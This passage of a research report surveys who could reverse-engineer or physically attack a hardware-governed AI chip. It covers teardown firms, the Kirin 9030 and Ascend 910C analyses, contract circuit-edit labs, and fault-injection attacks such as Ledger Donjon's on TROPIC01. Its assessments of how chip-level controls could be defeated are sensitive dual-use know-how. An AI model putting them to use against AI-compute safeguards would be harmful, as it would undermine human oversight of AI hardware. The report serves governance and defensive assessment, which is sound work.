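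Better public results would require shared images, because software that recognises wires and transistors needs many labelled examples. Karadağ and colleagues report that real SEM images rarely become public, often for legal reasons. An image of a commercial chip may reveal the maker's intellectual property, and software licences and non-disclosure agreements can restrict what researchers publish. The EU might also treat tools for reverse-engineering chips, even open-source ones, as dual-use (civilian and military) technology and require approval to export them.

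According to the survey, the only lawful way to publish realistic images with a full answer key is to take an open-source design, manufacture it with an open process design kit (the factory's data on how to lay out a circuit) and photograph the result. The images would help train people and software, though the chips would not be leading-edge.

The Bochum team was unusually open about its experiment and released its images and programs. However, its public data set, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, contains only an abstracted version of the design files, reduced mainly to the outlines of the cells. Other researchers can repeat the search for changed cells, but they can't use the files to test whether a program recovers the complete circuit.

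These restrictions slow open research much more than they would slow an attacker. A state that wanted to defeat a governed AI chip would not ask the manufacturer for permission to photograph it, and it could keep its training images to itself. The survey points out that legal limits often bind only those who obey the law. Looser rules would make its researchers' own work easier, but the argument is sound. The restrictions do limit what a poorly funded attacker can download.

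### Who pays, and where the researchers go

Public money supports much of this work. The German Research Foundation and the European Research Council helped fund the Bochum experiment, and Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office took part in it. AISEC's projects receive funding from programmes run by the EU, the German research ministry and the state of Bavaria, many of which aim to make Europe less dependent on foreign chips. A fellowship from the Leverhulme Trust, a charity, supported Courbon at Cambridge while he worked on partially reverse-engineering 45–90 nm chips. *From an overview of hardware reverse engineering techniques to the practical evaluation* (2018) describes that work.

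Some of the money comes from industry. Skorobogatov's thesis work drew on a European smartcard project as well as the equipment support from NDS and Hitachi. Both companies had good reasons to want to know how people break chips. The support does not seem to have silenced him about Hitachi. He later named it among 33 manufacturers whose chips he had tested, and he found most of the chips vulnerable.

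The sponsor had more control over the ProASIC3 work. Quo Vadis Labs owned the technique, and anyone who wanted to develop it commercially needed a licence. Skorobogatov wrote that export controls and a strict non-disclosure agreement covered its details, and that private individuals could not have them. In a letter to government officials, he warned of hidden flaws in foreign-made chips and asked for money to examine more such chips. Like many researchers in the field, he needed to persuade somebody that the threat was serious to get funding.

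Companies and public bodies therefore influence which chips researchers attack and what they may reveal. They also gain access to skilled people without employing them full time. The clearest case is the shared team at Saint-Étienne, where a chip maker and a card maker work beside academics who attack products like theirs.

Researchers move between academic and commercial work quite easily. Courbon earned his doctorate at Saint-Étienne, moved to Cambridge, and founded a company called Ethicronics while leading a University of Cambridge project, co-funded by an industrial partner, on physical attacks. According to his personal website, Lichao Wu was an evaluator at SGS Brightsight from 2017 to 2024 while also doing academic research, which won a dissertation prize in 2023. He led or took part in evaluations for major chip designers, so he had experience of both published and confidential attacks.

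A few careers cannot show where most graduates go. But Karadağ and colleagues say the field lacks a broad supply of trained people, and that public research and teaching are among the few ways into it. Anyone recruiting these specialists would have a small group to choose from and could find many of their names on research papers.

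## What do commercial teardown firms learn from leading-edge chips?

Commercial teardown firms work on much newer chips than most university groups. They buy a product soon after it goes on sale, open its chips, delayer or slice them, and photograph the structures inside. Rival chip makers buy the findings to compare designs, manufacturing methods and costs. Patent owners want evidence that a product uses their inventions, while investors and governments want to know which companies can make what. Few of these customers need to know what every gate on a chip does, so the firms have little commercial reason to find out.

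### TechInsights

The best-known teardown firm is TechInsights, of Ottawa. It began inside MOSAID, a memory-chip designer that started dissecting memory chips in the 1980s. MOSAID's reports included detailed circuit schematics, according to Ottawa Business Journal's *Intelligent move*. MOSAID spun off the business in 1989 as Semiconductor Insights, later renamed TechInsights. In 2016 TechInsights merged with Chipworks, a strong local competitor.

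The company began with custom projects for individual clients, then started reselling the material as reports. Customers now get most of its work through an online platform. Oakley Capital, the private equity firm that owns a majority of the company, credits itself in its profile *TechInsights* with moving the company from one-off projects to subscriptions. Oakley first invested in 2017, and in 2022 one of its funds sold its stake while another took a majority alongside CVC Growth Funds. The selling fund earned about 18.8 times its money, according to CVC's *Oakley agrees sale of TechInsights and follow on investment* (2021), so chip analysis can be profitable.

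TechInsights sells the same report to many subscribers, whereas a client who commissions a private study may keep it secret. Someone planning an attack on a popular chip might therefore be able to buy the early imaging work instead of doing it.

Staff figures for TechInsights vary with the date and who is counted. Oakley mentions more than 200 engineers and experts, while an undated article in the Ottawa Business Journal reports more than 500 employees, up from about 400 a year earlier. TechInsights bought several market research, pricing and supply-chain analysis businesses between 2019 and 2021, so many of the 500 probably never handle chips. It has subsidiaries in the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea, but their names do not show which ones run laboratories.

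TechInsights' merger announcement, TechInsights (2016), is also vague about the company's instruments, mentioning patented techniques and sophisticated equipment without naming any machine. Its reports are more informative because they contain images from scanning and transmission electron microscopes. A transmission electron microscope (TEM) sends electrons through an extremely thin slice of the chip and can resolve details smaller than a nanometre.

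### SemiAnalysis opens a competing laboratory

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers the chip industry, announced a teardown laboratory in Hillsboro, Oregon. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) presented the laboratory's first public results. SemiAnalysis had spent 18 months building the laboratory and had already earned money from taking apart data-centre chips. One job was an optical connection module that belonged to a major customer of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and had an electronic chip stacked inside it. SemiAnalysis also accepts commissions for custom teardowns.

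Ahmad and Wagner, who were advertising a rival service, are scathing about TechInsights. They write that its owners are selling it, although Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* pointed out that nobody had officially confirmed a sale. They also write that TechInsights has underinvested in equipment after decades with almost no credible competition, but the claim about competition overlooks its competitor Chipworks.

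Oakley argues that TechInsights' patented processes, proprietary equipment, specialised staff and database make the business hard to enter, but SemiAnalysis entered it in 18 months without outside investors. It set up in Hillsboro, a good place to recruit because Intel develops its manufacturing processes there. A wealthy company or a state could probably build a similar imaging laboratory in about the same time if it could hire the people.

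### Taking apart the Kirin 9030

That first public teardown was of the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. Huawei's chip arm, HiSilicon, designed it, and SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, makes it. Export controls deny SMIC the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, so analysts wanted to know how far it had got with older deep ultraviolet machines.

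The team first examined the package using X-ray tomography and cross-sections, which showed memory dies stacked above the processor. The team identified the memory as Samsung's in some phones and the Chinese maker CXMT's in others.

It then photographed the processor die, which measures about 140 mm², and labelled the main blocks, such as processor cores, graphics units and caches. The team compared the picture with one of the previous Kirin and saw that Huawei had fitted an extra core and larger caches into nearly the same area. The photograph did not show whether Huawei had changed the internal design of the smallest cores, but Ahmad and Wagner inferred from speed and power measurements on working phones that it had.

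To study the manufacturing process, the team cut thin slices through selected parts of the die in two perpendicular directions and imaged them with a TEM. Most of the published close-ups cover less than 600 nm of the chip, and the widest covers about 4,600 nm. From the images, the team measured the pitch, or repeat distance, of the transistors' fins, their gates and the wires above them. It did the same for a cheaper phone chip, the MediaTek Helio G99, which TSMC makes with its N6 process.

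| Measurement | SMIC N+3 (Kirin 9030) | TSMC N6 (Helio G99) |
|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Ratio of fin height to width | About 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wires | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm |
| Estimated transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

Ahmad and Wagner estimated transistor density with a standard formula rather than counting transistors. The formula uses the areas of two common circuits, a simple logic gate (weighted 60%) and a flip-flop that stores one bit (40%). Those areas depend mainly on gate pitch and cell height. In SMIC's new process, both are 9.5% smaller than in its previous one, so the same cell takes up about 18% less space. The new process has the same gate pitch as TSMC's N6, and its 5% advantage in density comes from its shorter cells.

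The formula gives a density for an idealised mix of circuits, and real chips are usually less dense. The Kirin's two largest types of cache, for example, reached only 62% and 66% of the theoretical maximum density for their memory cells.

The team meant to slice through graphics logic but cut into the neighbouring memory instead, which it discovered by using X-ray spectroscopy to investigate a strange arrangement of fins. The mistake helped the team work out how SMIC had patterned the chip's fins. Those in the processor cores fitted two explanations, but the memory's fins favoured the simpler one, in which SMIC prints lines 128 nm apart and uses extra processing steps to divide each interval into four.

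Ahmad and Wagner concluded that SMIC had matched the density of TSMC's N6 through more complicated and expensive manufacturing. The lowest wires on SMIC's chip are closer together than the 36 nm Intel uses in its Panther Lake processors, but Ahmad and Wagner call this comparison cherry-picked. Overall, SMIC's process fits 38% fewer transistors per square millimetre than the densest version of Intel's 18A. Since the laboratory could measure SMIC's lowest wires, it can measure features about as small as the finest wires on a leading-edge chip.

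From the cross-sections, the team could tell double from quadruple patterning, but not what wavelength of light SMIC used. The view that SMIC did not use EUV therefore also depends on export controls having kept EUV machines out of its factories. The team also sampled only a few places and warned that its smallest measurements were approximate.

### How quickly the results appeared

TechInsights had published its first findings on the chip six months earlier, on 8 December 2025 (Reuters, *Huawei Smartphone Uses Chinese Kirin 9030 Chip*, 2025). Some of the memory in SemiAnalysis's phones had been packaged in early November, so TechInsights probably identified the process within weeks of the phones going on sale.

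TechInsights' fuller study of the chip came later. Its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026), published in March, covers the chip's structure and materials. Its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* then reconstructed the sequence of manufacturing steps and the full set of masks, the templates that carry the pattern for each layer. These publication dates do not measure the labour involved.

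The two firms broadly agree. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) also describes an improved 7 nm process that remains well behind TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Agreement between competitors is reassuring, but SemiAnalysis published second, and TechInsights shares its detailed measurements only with subscribers, so it is hard for others to compare the findings closely.

They disagree about what the chip means for AI. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that the process will not be viable for data-centre chips, which are much larger, so too many would have defects. Ahmad and Wagner think the same manufacturing experience could contribute to Huawei's AI accelerators. Neither forecast comes directly from the teardown. Phone chips bought in a shop have already passed the factory's tests, so they cannot show how many others failed.

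### Whose dies are in the Ascend 910C?

The most consequential teardown of an AI chip was of Huawei's Ascend 910C. TechInsights had analysed its predecessor, the 910B, in 2024. In August 2025 it announced that it had obtained a 910C and released its initial analyses to early-access subscribers (TechInsights (2025)).

The results became public that October. In multiple samples, TechInsights found dies it concluded TSMC had made, along with older high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The findings were politically sensitive because Huawei presents its AI chips as an alternative to foreign technology, and export controls bar TSMC from making such dies for it.

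TSMC did not dispute the identification. According to Notebookcheck, it replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had examined in October 2024, and that it had since stopped producing and selling the chips. This makes the central finding very credible. But a handful of samples cannot establish how many 910Cs contain TSMC dies, when Huawei acquired them or who helped it. Investigators would need sales and shipping records for that.

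The case also shows how teardown firms could help enforce rules on AI chips. An inspector who doubted a chip's declared origin could send a sample to such a firm and get an answer without relying on the owner's word.

### From images to a netlist or a key

An attacker who wanted to defeat a governed AI chip would need a netlist, which requires images of every wire and connection in the circuit of interest, on every layer. The Kirin team needed only a few slices, because a chip repeats the same kinds of transistor and cell many times.

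Scanning a whole chip would take a great deal of microscope time. At the estimated density, the Kirin's die could hold up to about 16 billion transistors, and it has 14 layers of metal wiring. At the rate of the Bochum team's scan of a 28 nm chip, one microscope would need about seven months to scan one layer of the Kirin. Each of the two logic dies in the Ascend 910C covers about 665 mm², according to the research institute Epoch AI, so one layer of one die would take nearly three years.

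Commercial laboratories could work faster than Bochum did, but they would need finer images. Even if their software misread only one transistor in a million, a netlist of the whole Kirin could contain 16,000 errors.

These totals overstate the work for an attacker who wants only the security module. At Bochum's rate, one square millimetre would take about a day and a half per layer, and a labelled photograph of the die could help locate the right area. The hard part would then be removing all those layers cleanly and understanding the circuit.

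TechInsights evidently already recovers parts of circuits from finished chips. It advertises "detailed circuit, layout, and process analysis" and says its products include schematics, which require tracing how a chip's components connect. It does not specify how large the recovered parts are or whether they come from the newest chips. Patent cases often concern one small circuit, so customers would have little reason to pay for analysis of the rest of the chip.

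Neither TechInsights nor SemiAnalysis advertises complete netlists of leading-edge processors or key extraction. Private commissions could go further, given that pay-TV pirates have hired such laboratories, but there is no public evidence that any teardown firm sells either.

Key extraction would also be a new line of work for such a firm. A sliced chip no longer runs, so a key that exists only while the chip is powered is lost before imaging. Some permanent memories keep their contents, as the Cambridge experiment on old flash chips showed, but reading them takes techniques that aren't needed to measure wires and fins. The firms' skills in opening packages and preparing samples would carry over, but nothing in their published work suggests that they probe running chips or defeat countermeasures.

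### China blacklists TechInsights

On 9 October 2025, six days after the Ascend findings became public, China's commerce ministry placed TechInsights and nine of its subsidiaries on its unreliable entity list. The list is a legal tool for punishing foreign organisations that China considers a threat to its sovereignty, security or development.

CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, translated the announcement in *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025). The announcement bars the listed organisations from trade involving China and from new investment there. It also forbids organisations and individuals in China from doing business or cooperating with them, and in particular from sending them data or sensitive information. Earlier listings had relied mainly on the bans on trade and investment, and CISTEC thinks the ministry added the rule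 on data with TechInsights in mind.

The ministry (MOFCOM) made one set of accusations against all 14 main entries: military and technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements concerning China" and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. It did not specify which applied to TechInsights. Most of the others were American defence companies, and the Taiwan accusation fits them better. The timing and the rule on data suggest that TechInsights was listed for its work on Huawei, and Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) made the same connection.

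China also tightened its export controls on rare earths that day, so the listing was part of a wider trade dispute. The listing is good evidence that Beijing treats independent chip analysis as a national security matter, but much weaker evidence that TechInsights works on any government's instructions. The company sells to governments, but also to banks and chip makers.

China's ban on TechInsights did not stop the company's teardowns. Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* predicted that TechInsights could still analyse any Chinese products it managed to buy abroad, and two months later the company published its first findings on the Kirin 9030. TechInsights has probably lost Chinese customers and contacts because of the ban, though how many is unclear.

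The ban also appears to have outlasted the trade truce of November 2025. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *New Updates for 05-Nov-2025* (2025), records that China ended or suspended its measures against American organisations listed that March and April, but does not mention those listed in October. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, shows no end date. While the ban lasts, a Chinese company that wants images of an American AI chip cannot lawfully buy them from TechInsights and would have to find another supplier or do the work in China.

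## What do contract failure-analysis laboratories sell, and to whom?

Contract failure-analysis laboratories work mainly for the companies that design and make the chips they examine, whereas teardown firms mostly cut up chips that their customers did not design. The laboratories sometimes have to return a chip in working order. They own microscopes similar to those of teardown firms, and many also sell circuit edit. They are probably the largest commercial source of the manual skills that an invasive attack needs.

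### Why chip companies send work out

A chip can fail because of a design mistake, a manufacturing flaw or damage during packaging, and its designer needs to know which before ordering more. The laboratory usually starts with X-rays or ultrasound, which leave the package intact. It then takes electrical measurements and looks for hot spots to narrow down where the fault is. Finally, technicians strip away layers of the chip or slice through it at that point and examine it under an electron microscope. Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, buy similar work to find out why too many chips on a wafer are faulty.

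胜科纳米 (2026), a Chinese laboratory company known in English as Wintech-Nano, calls this outsourcing "Labless", by analogy with "fabless" chip designers that own no factory. It argues that few companies can afford every instrument they might need, and that an in-house laboratory alternates between too much urgent work and idle machines. It adds that in-house engineers tend to know only their own stage of production, and that an outside laboratory has less reason to blame someone else for a defect. Wintech-Nano profits from this argument, but its rivals' customers seem to agree with it. Even TSMC uses the Taiwanese laboratory Msscorps, according to Taipei Times (2025).

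AI has added to the demand. The Taiwanese company MA-tek attributed its record revenue in 2025 to work on AI chips for cloud companies, and named Google and Meta among the companies designing their own (Taipei Times, 2026). These customers have outside laboratories look for potential defects before they send a design to the factory and again during trial production, according to an article by 魏 for the Taiwanese financial news service Anue. Contract laboratories can therefore see an AI chip long before a teardown firm could buy one.

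### Circuit edit as a service

Circuit edit lets engineers test a correction to a suspected design mistake before the company orders new masks, which cost millions of dollars for an advanced chip. A laboratory rewires a few existing chips with a FIB, the engineers run those chips, and the company orders masks only if the correction works. If they skipped this test and their diagnosis was wrong, they would pay for the masks, wait months for the factory to deliver, and then have to start again.

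The customer normally supplies the chips, a list of connections to change, and layout files, which record the position and shape of every wire and transistor on each layer. The operator aligns the layout with landmarks visible on the die and uses it to find the wires, most of which are hidden beneath others. The layout also shows where a cut would be least likely to damage neighbouring circuitry. In many advanced processors the front of the die faces down into the package, so operators often work through the thinned silicon on the back.

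An attacker's edit is physically the same as a laboratory's, because the ion beam cuts a wire in the same way whether the wire leads to a faulty logic block or to a tamper sensor. Msscorps' *MSS Investor Presentation 2026* (2026) lists "signal lead technology" for both sides of the die among the company's circuit-edit services, which presumably means bringing an internal signal out to where an engineer can measure it. Lomne's hypothetical attacker does much the same to a smartcard chip, adding contact pads to an internal bus to read it.

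Msscorps also lists backside editing of 5 nm chips. These are much closer to current AI hardware than the chips in most published academic work, since Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips use manufacturing processes from TSMC's 5 nm family. But the claim is a single entry in an investor presentation, with no success rate or description of the edits. Cutting one accessible wire on a 5 nm chip would be far easier than making a dozen changes in a dense block.

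The customer differs from an attacker mainly in having the chip's layout file. Lomne's attacker had the layout and devised the attack in four weeks. An outsider would first have to reconstruct the layout from other copies of the chip, which could extend the work to months or years.

Laboratories that have edited an AI chip are also targets for theft, because they may still hold layout data that would let a thief skip much of the reverse engineering. Customers can limit the damage by sending only the part of the layout around the edit, but if it covers the security module, that may be all a thief needs.

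### The main firms

MA-tek, iST and Msscorps are based in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, and Wintech-Nano is based in Suzhou. In the United States, Eurofins EAG, part of the European testing group Eurofins, also sells failure analysis and circuit edit.

MA-tek's staff figure in the table comes from a presentation by 長谷川 (2024), of its Japanese subsidiary. The iST figures come from the financial data site Stock Analysis' *Integrated Service Technology Inc. (TPEX:3289)*. The Wintech-Nano number is an estimate based on 胜科纳米's *2026年限制性股票激励计划（草案）摘要公告* (2026), a share plan in which ten people make up 1.06% of the workforce.

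| Firm | Annual revenue | Staff | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA-tek | NT$5.55 billion (US$176 million), 2025 | 1,300 | Taiwan, China, Japan |
| iST | NT$4.72 billion (about US$150 million), year to September 2025 | 913 | Head office in Hsinchu |
| Msscorps | NT$2.18 billion (about US$69 million), 2025 | 842 | Hsinchu area, Shenzhen, Japan, United States |
| Wintech-Nano | RMB 530 million (about US$75 million), 2025 | About 940 | Singapore and at least six places in China |

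The four firms employ about 4,000 people, many times the number of evaluators at Brightsight, but most of them probably never rewire a chip. At Msscorps, materials analysis for factories and their suppliers accounts for over 80% of revenue, and the category that includes circuit edit made up only about 11% in late 2025. The balance is different at iST. Craft's company profile, *Integrated Service Technology*, describes the firm as specialising in debugging and modifying chips.

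All four have customers at or near the leading edge, but the process node a firm advertises often applies to only one of its techniques. Wintech-Nano claims to cover nodes down to 3 nm. *国内半导体第三方检测分析稀缺标的* (谢 and 丁, 2025), a research report on the company's share offering, connects this claim with nanoprobing, in which an operator places extremely fine needles on individual transistors to find a fault. The report says Wintech-Nano was the first commercial laboratory in mainland China able to do nanoprobing. An affiliate of 谢 and 丁's employer, the brokerage Huatai, sponsored the offering, so they had an interest in presenting the company favourably.

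Nanoprobing at 3 nm usually requires delayering the chip first, so it could not capture a key that appears only while the chip runs.

Msscorps reports that several companies have validated one of its polishing methods on 3 nm products. Polishing that removes whole layers evenly is also an early step towards recovering a netlist, but Msscorps lists this method under advanced packaging, so it may concern the package more than the die. MA-tek has gone further than 3 nm in materials analysis. Taipei Times (2025) reported that it works for Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese company developing 2 nm chips. MA-tek had earlier opened laboratories in Kumamoto and Nagoya to serve Japanese customers and planned a third in Hokkaido, according to Taipei Times (2024).

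Several of these firms work for both American and Chinese companies. Wintech-Nano's customers include Qualcomm, Broadcom and the American equipment maker Applied Materials, as well as Chinese factories and a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute. Its most important customer is identified only as "Customer A", a leading Chinese semiconductor company. In August 2024, Customer A had RMB 65 million in outstanding orders, over nine times as much as any other customer the Huatai analysts listed. Msscorps's customers include Nvidia and Apple. It opened a Shenzhen branch in August 2025 and a US laboratory the following month. It expects work in China and overseas to grow from 19% of its revenue in late 2025 to 32% a year later.

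A customer's choice of laboratory is therefore weak evidence of which country's chips the staff have experience with. A government also could not easily separate the people who help debug American AI chips from those who do work for Chinese chip companies, since some share an employer.

Such a laboratory is expensive for a private company to set up, but a state could easily afford one. Wintech-Nano had fixed assets of RMB 1.11 billion at the end of 2025, including buildings as well as instruments, which was about twice its annual revenue. It budgeted RMB 172 million (about US$24 million) for a testing and research centre in Singapore. In August 2026 it removed the project from a planned share sale to avoid delays from overseas-investment approvals, and said it would raise the money itself (胜科纳米, *关于2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票预案及相关文件修订情况说明的公告*, 2026).

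Laboratories with expensive machines are also under pressure to keep them busy. Wintech-Nano's revenue rose by 28% in 2025 but its profit fell by 24%, and it blamed a further fall in profit in early 2026 on depreciation and research costs. Msscorps' gross margin was only about 20% in 2025, and the company expected it to recover as depreciation eased, according to Taipei Times (2025). A laboratory in this position has a reason to accept an unfamiliar customer who pays well, although it could lose far more money if a scandal drove away a large chip maker.

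### How a job comes in

Wintech-Nano finds customers through direct approaches, referrals and conferences. Its staff look at the sample and the customer's problem, design and run a series of tests, and send a report. The company keeps a file on each customer and sets credit terms according to the customer's finances, reputation and past dealings. These checks would help identify customers who might not pay. The annual report summary that describes them does not mention proof that the customer owns the chip, but a document for investors would be unlikely to include such a rule.

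In circuit edit, having the layout files may serve as informal proof that a customer is authorized to modify the chip, since few people outside the company that designed it should have them. An operator might well question a customer who wanted a modern processor rewired but had no layout. A customer who ordered only delayering and photographs would not need the layout and would attract less attention.

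Contract laboratories are very unlikely to require proof for every job that the customer owns the design. Msscorps includes "IC Reverse", presumably reverse engineering, in its general failure-analysis services. Stock Analysis' *Materials Analysis Technology Inc. (TPEX:3587)* lists benchmark analysis and intellectual property services among MA-tek's offerings. Benchmarking often means comparing a product with a competitor's, and the competitor would have no reason to consent. Contract laboratories that do this work are doing much the same thing as teardown firms.

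The safeguards these firms advertise mostly protect the paying customer's secrets. Chip companies assess a laboratory's confidentiality and technical ability before giving it work, and they dislike changing laboratories because they would have to repeat the assessment. Msscorps promises strict protection of proprietary information, which the Taiwanese chip industry calls "PIP", and has set aside a laboratory in Zhubei, near Hsinchu, as an "AI Client Zone".

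Msscorps's standard terms forbid anyone but the intended recipient from using or distributing a report without authorisation. Customers must consult the company before using a report in advertising or a lawsuit, and may not use parts of a report separately. According to the terms, the results rest solely on information and samples from the applicant. The terms place no limits on which chips a customer may submit.

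A chip may also pass through more laboratories than its owner expects. Wintech-Nano sends some work to other laboratories when it runs short of machine time or lacks a technique. The second laboratory may then have to rely on Wintech-Nano's knowledge of the customer. Smartcard evaluators who borrow a FIB face stricter rules.

### What they lack for an attack

A failure-analysis team given only a governed AI chip would probably struggle to find its security module. The team's usual methods start from a symptom, such as a hot spot or a leaking transistor, and trace it to a cause. A working tamper sensor produces no such symptom. Even with a layout file, an engineer who had never studied security might not recognise the wire that carries the sensor's alarm, or realise that a second circuit checks whether the sensor is still connected.

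The customer's cooperation also makes ordinary jobs easier than an attack. A designer can provide test modes, switch off protections or supply samples that contain no real keys. If an edit fails, the laboratory asks for another chip and the designer helps find the cause. On a governed chip, the same mistake could make the chip erase the key the attacker wanted, and the attacker would not have the designer's help in finding out what went wrong.

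These laboratories know how to keep an undefended chip working, since a circuit edit is useless if it destroys the chip. Some also know how to run AI chips outside a data centre. 魏 reports that MA-tek offers ageing tests at 800 to 1,500 watts for cloud companies' chips. This experience would help an attacker power and cool a chip, but chips normally stay in their packages during such tests. A chip is harder to cool with its lid off and its back thinned, although an attacker might need to power only the security module.

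A client with its own security experts could fill many of these gaps. The experts could order images of the relevant layers, reconstruct that part of the layout themselves, choose which wires to target, write the test programs and interpret the signals. The FIB operator would then receive a map and a list of connections, much as in an ordinary job. Smartcard evaluators may divide the work in the same way, but they have the chip maker's documents. An outside client would first have to reconstruct that information or steal it.

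Experience with defended chips at advanced nodes would be harder to find. Smartcard evaluators know how sensors and shields react to an attack, but mostly from work on smartcards. The FIB operators at contract laboratories may have edited much newer chips, but usually with the designer's help. A team of both would probably ruin a number of AI chips while it learned. The laboratories' service is also built around editing a few prototypes at a time, which would be far too slow for every chip in a data centre.

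## What do security consultancies and test-bench vendors offer?

An attack on a governed AI chip would need specialists who know how protected chips fail and specialists who can take a die apart. Some security consultancies employ both. Chip and device makers pay these firms to break their products before a hostile party does, and the firms also attack chips on their own initiative, for publicity or prizes. Several companies both offer these services and sell benches for fault injection and side-channel analysis.

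### Consultancies and in-house attack teams

The American consultancy IOActive has published one of the most detailed recent accounts of an invasive attack. In *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues give their job titles at the firm: two security consultants, a semiconductor engineer, a laboratory technician and the senior director of "Silicon Lab Services". A contract failure-analysis laboratory would have people like the last three but probably not the security consultants. IOActive's website, where the firm posted *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced* (2025), also advertises supply-chain checks and training. The ten industries it lists the firm as serving, from energy to transport, do not include government or defence, although the firm could have such clients without advertising it.

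Texplained, a French firm, specialises in reverse-engineering chips and sells software that turns microscope images into a netlist.

In 2010 the researcher Christopher Tarnovsky broke the Infineon SLE 66 CL PE, a Common Criteria-certified security chip used in satellite-TV cards and in the modules that protect a computer's keys. He opened the package with chemicals, edited the circuit with a focused ion beam (FIB) and probed the internal wires. *How Hard Is It to Hack a Secure Chip?*, a blog post by the cryptocurrency-wallet maker Tangem, reports that the attack took months and needed specialised equipment.

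Ledger, which makes hardware wallets (small devices that store the keys to cryptocurrency), has an in-house security laboratory called the Donjon. The Donjon is not strictly a consultancy, but it also attacks other companies' chips, including some in rival wallets. In *DeepCover DS28C36*, Abdellatif and Hériveaux used two laser beams to attack an Analog Devices chip that the Coldcard Mk4 wallet relies on.

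In June 2026 Ledger Donjon published an attack on TROPIC01, a secure element, or small chip that protects keys inside a larger product. Its maker, Tropic Square, publishes most of the design. *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes how Charles Christen and Leo Benito made the chip accept an invalid signature by firing a laser through the back of the die while the chip was checking the signature on new firmware. A second pulse at start-up made it run the altered firmware. The project began on 23 December 2025 and first succeeded on 26 January 2026. After that, causing both faults took about an hour on average.

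TROPIC01 has laser detectors, but even with them switched on, the attack worked at some positions without triggering an alarm. Tropic Square then suggested disabling the mode in which the chip accepts updates. Christen and Benito found that another laser pulse could force the chip back into that mode nearly 90% of the time, and the whole attack still took less than an hour.

The chip's secrets took longer to reach than its firmware. A separate hardware block protects them, and the processor cannot access that block directly. The team spent a month trying to get past it and failed. Tropic Square then announced that it had found a way through, but gave no details. Christen and Benito tried again and found vulnerabilities that together defeated the block.

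Governed AI chips would depend on similar signature checks, so the attack shows the risk of relying on a single check. However, the team could read the check's source code, and Tropic Square had supplied samples that let the team turn off the laser detectors while it looked for the right place to aim. An outsider might lack these advantages.

### What a bench contains, and who buys one

A voltage bench is the simplest kind. It has a circuit that briefly interrupts the chip's power supply, electronics that time the interruption, and a computer that repeats the attempt thousands of times with small variations. An electromagnetic bench sends a high-voltage pulse through a small coil held over the chip, which disturbs only the circuitry nearby. A laser bench needs a laser, a microscope and a positioning stage that moves in very small steps. The microscope lenses are among the most expensive parts,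 according to Ledger Donjon's *Mounting a low-cost laser bench* (2022).

For side-channel analysis, an oscilloscope records the chip's power use or emissions while it handles a key. Software then searches the recordings for patterns. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025) puts the usual number of recordings at hundreds of thousands or even millions.

ENISA puts voltage benches in its cheapest class, up to €10,000, and electromagnetic and high-end laser benches in the class from €10,000 to €200,000. Keysight, which took over Riscure, sells equipment at the expensive end. The Riscure Laser Station costs up to $150,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser based processor hacking*. The French company eShard sells analysis software and offers laser benches with ALPhANOV, a French optics centre whose laser the Donjon used against TROPIC01. NewAE, a Canadian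 company, sells smaller and cheaper tools called ChipWhisperer.

The same companies also teach, because a test bench is of little use to someone who does not know when and where to aim it. NewAE sells practice targets as well as tools. One, described in the ChipWhisperer documentation, carries an RP2350, a cheap microcontroller with built-in defences, so that users can practise power analysis and fault injection and test the chip's glitch detectors.

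The benches' natural buyers are evaluation laboratories, which must have such equipment to keep their licences, along with chip makers, device makers and universities. Governments also have reasons to buy them. Police forces and intelligence agencies often want to read locked devices, and a state that certifies smartcards may want to check its laboratories' results. Any government could afford a bench at these prices, but neither buyer nor seller has much reason to publicise such a sale, so it is hard to estimate how many benches governments own.

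### The RP2350 Hacking Challenge

The most directly comparable attacks also target the RP2350. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, launched the chip in August 2024, and a single one costs $1.10. It has several defences that designers also propose for governed AI chips, including secure boot and antifuses that store keys and security settings. Glitch detectors halt the chip when the supply voltage is disturbed, and a small coprocessor adds random delays and double-checks important values.

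Before the launch, Raspberry Pi had two well-known specialists, Thomas Roth of Hextree and Colin O'Flynn of NewAE, test the chip, according to its *Can you hack our new chip*. It then opened the testing to everyone. Under the rules in Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* (2024), entrants had to make a locked chip run unsigned code and use that access to read a 128-bit secret from its antifuse memory. Three judges, one of them independent, would choose a single winner.

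The challenge opened on 8 August 2024 with a $10,000 prize and a one-month deadline. Nobody won, so Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. The rules excluded the company's own staff, people under sanctions, and residents of Russia, Iran, North Korea and a few other places, but allowed residents of China to enter.

Raspberry Pi received four valid entries by the new deadline and paid the full $20,000 for each. Hextree found a fifth attack outside the contest, in work that Raspberry Pi had commissioned. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes all five.

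| Attacker | Method | Result | Physical change to the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
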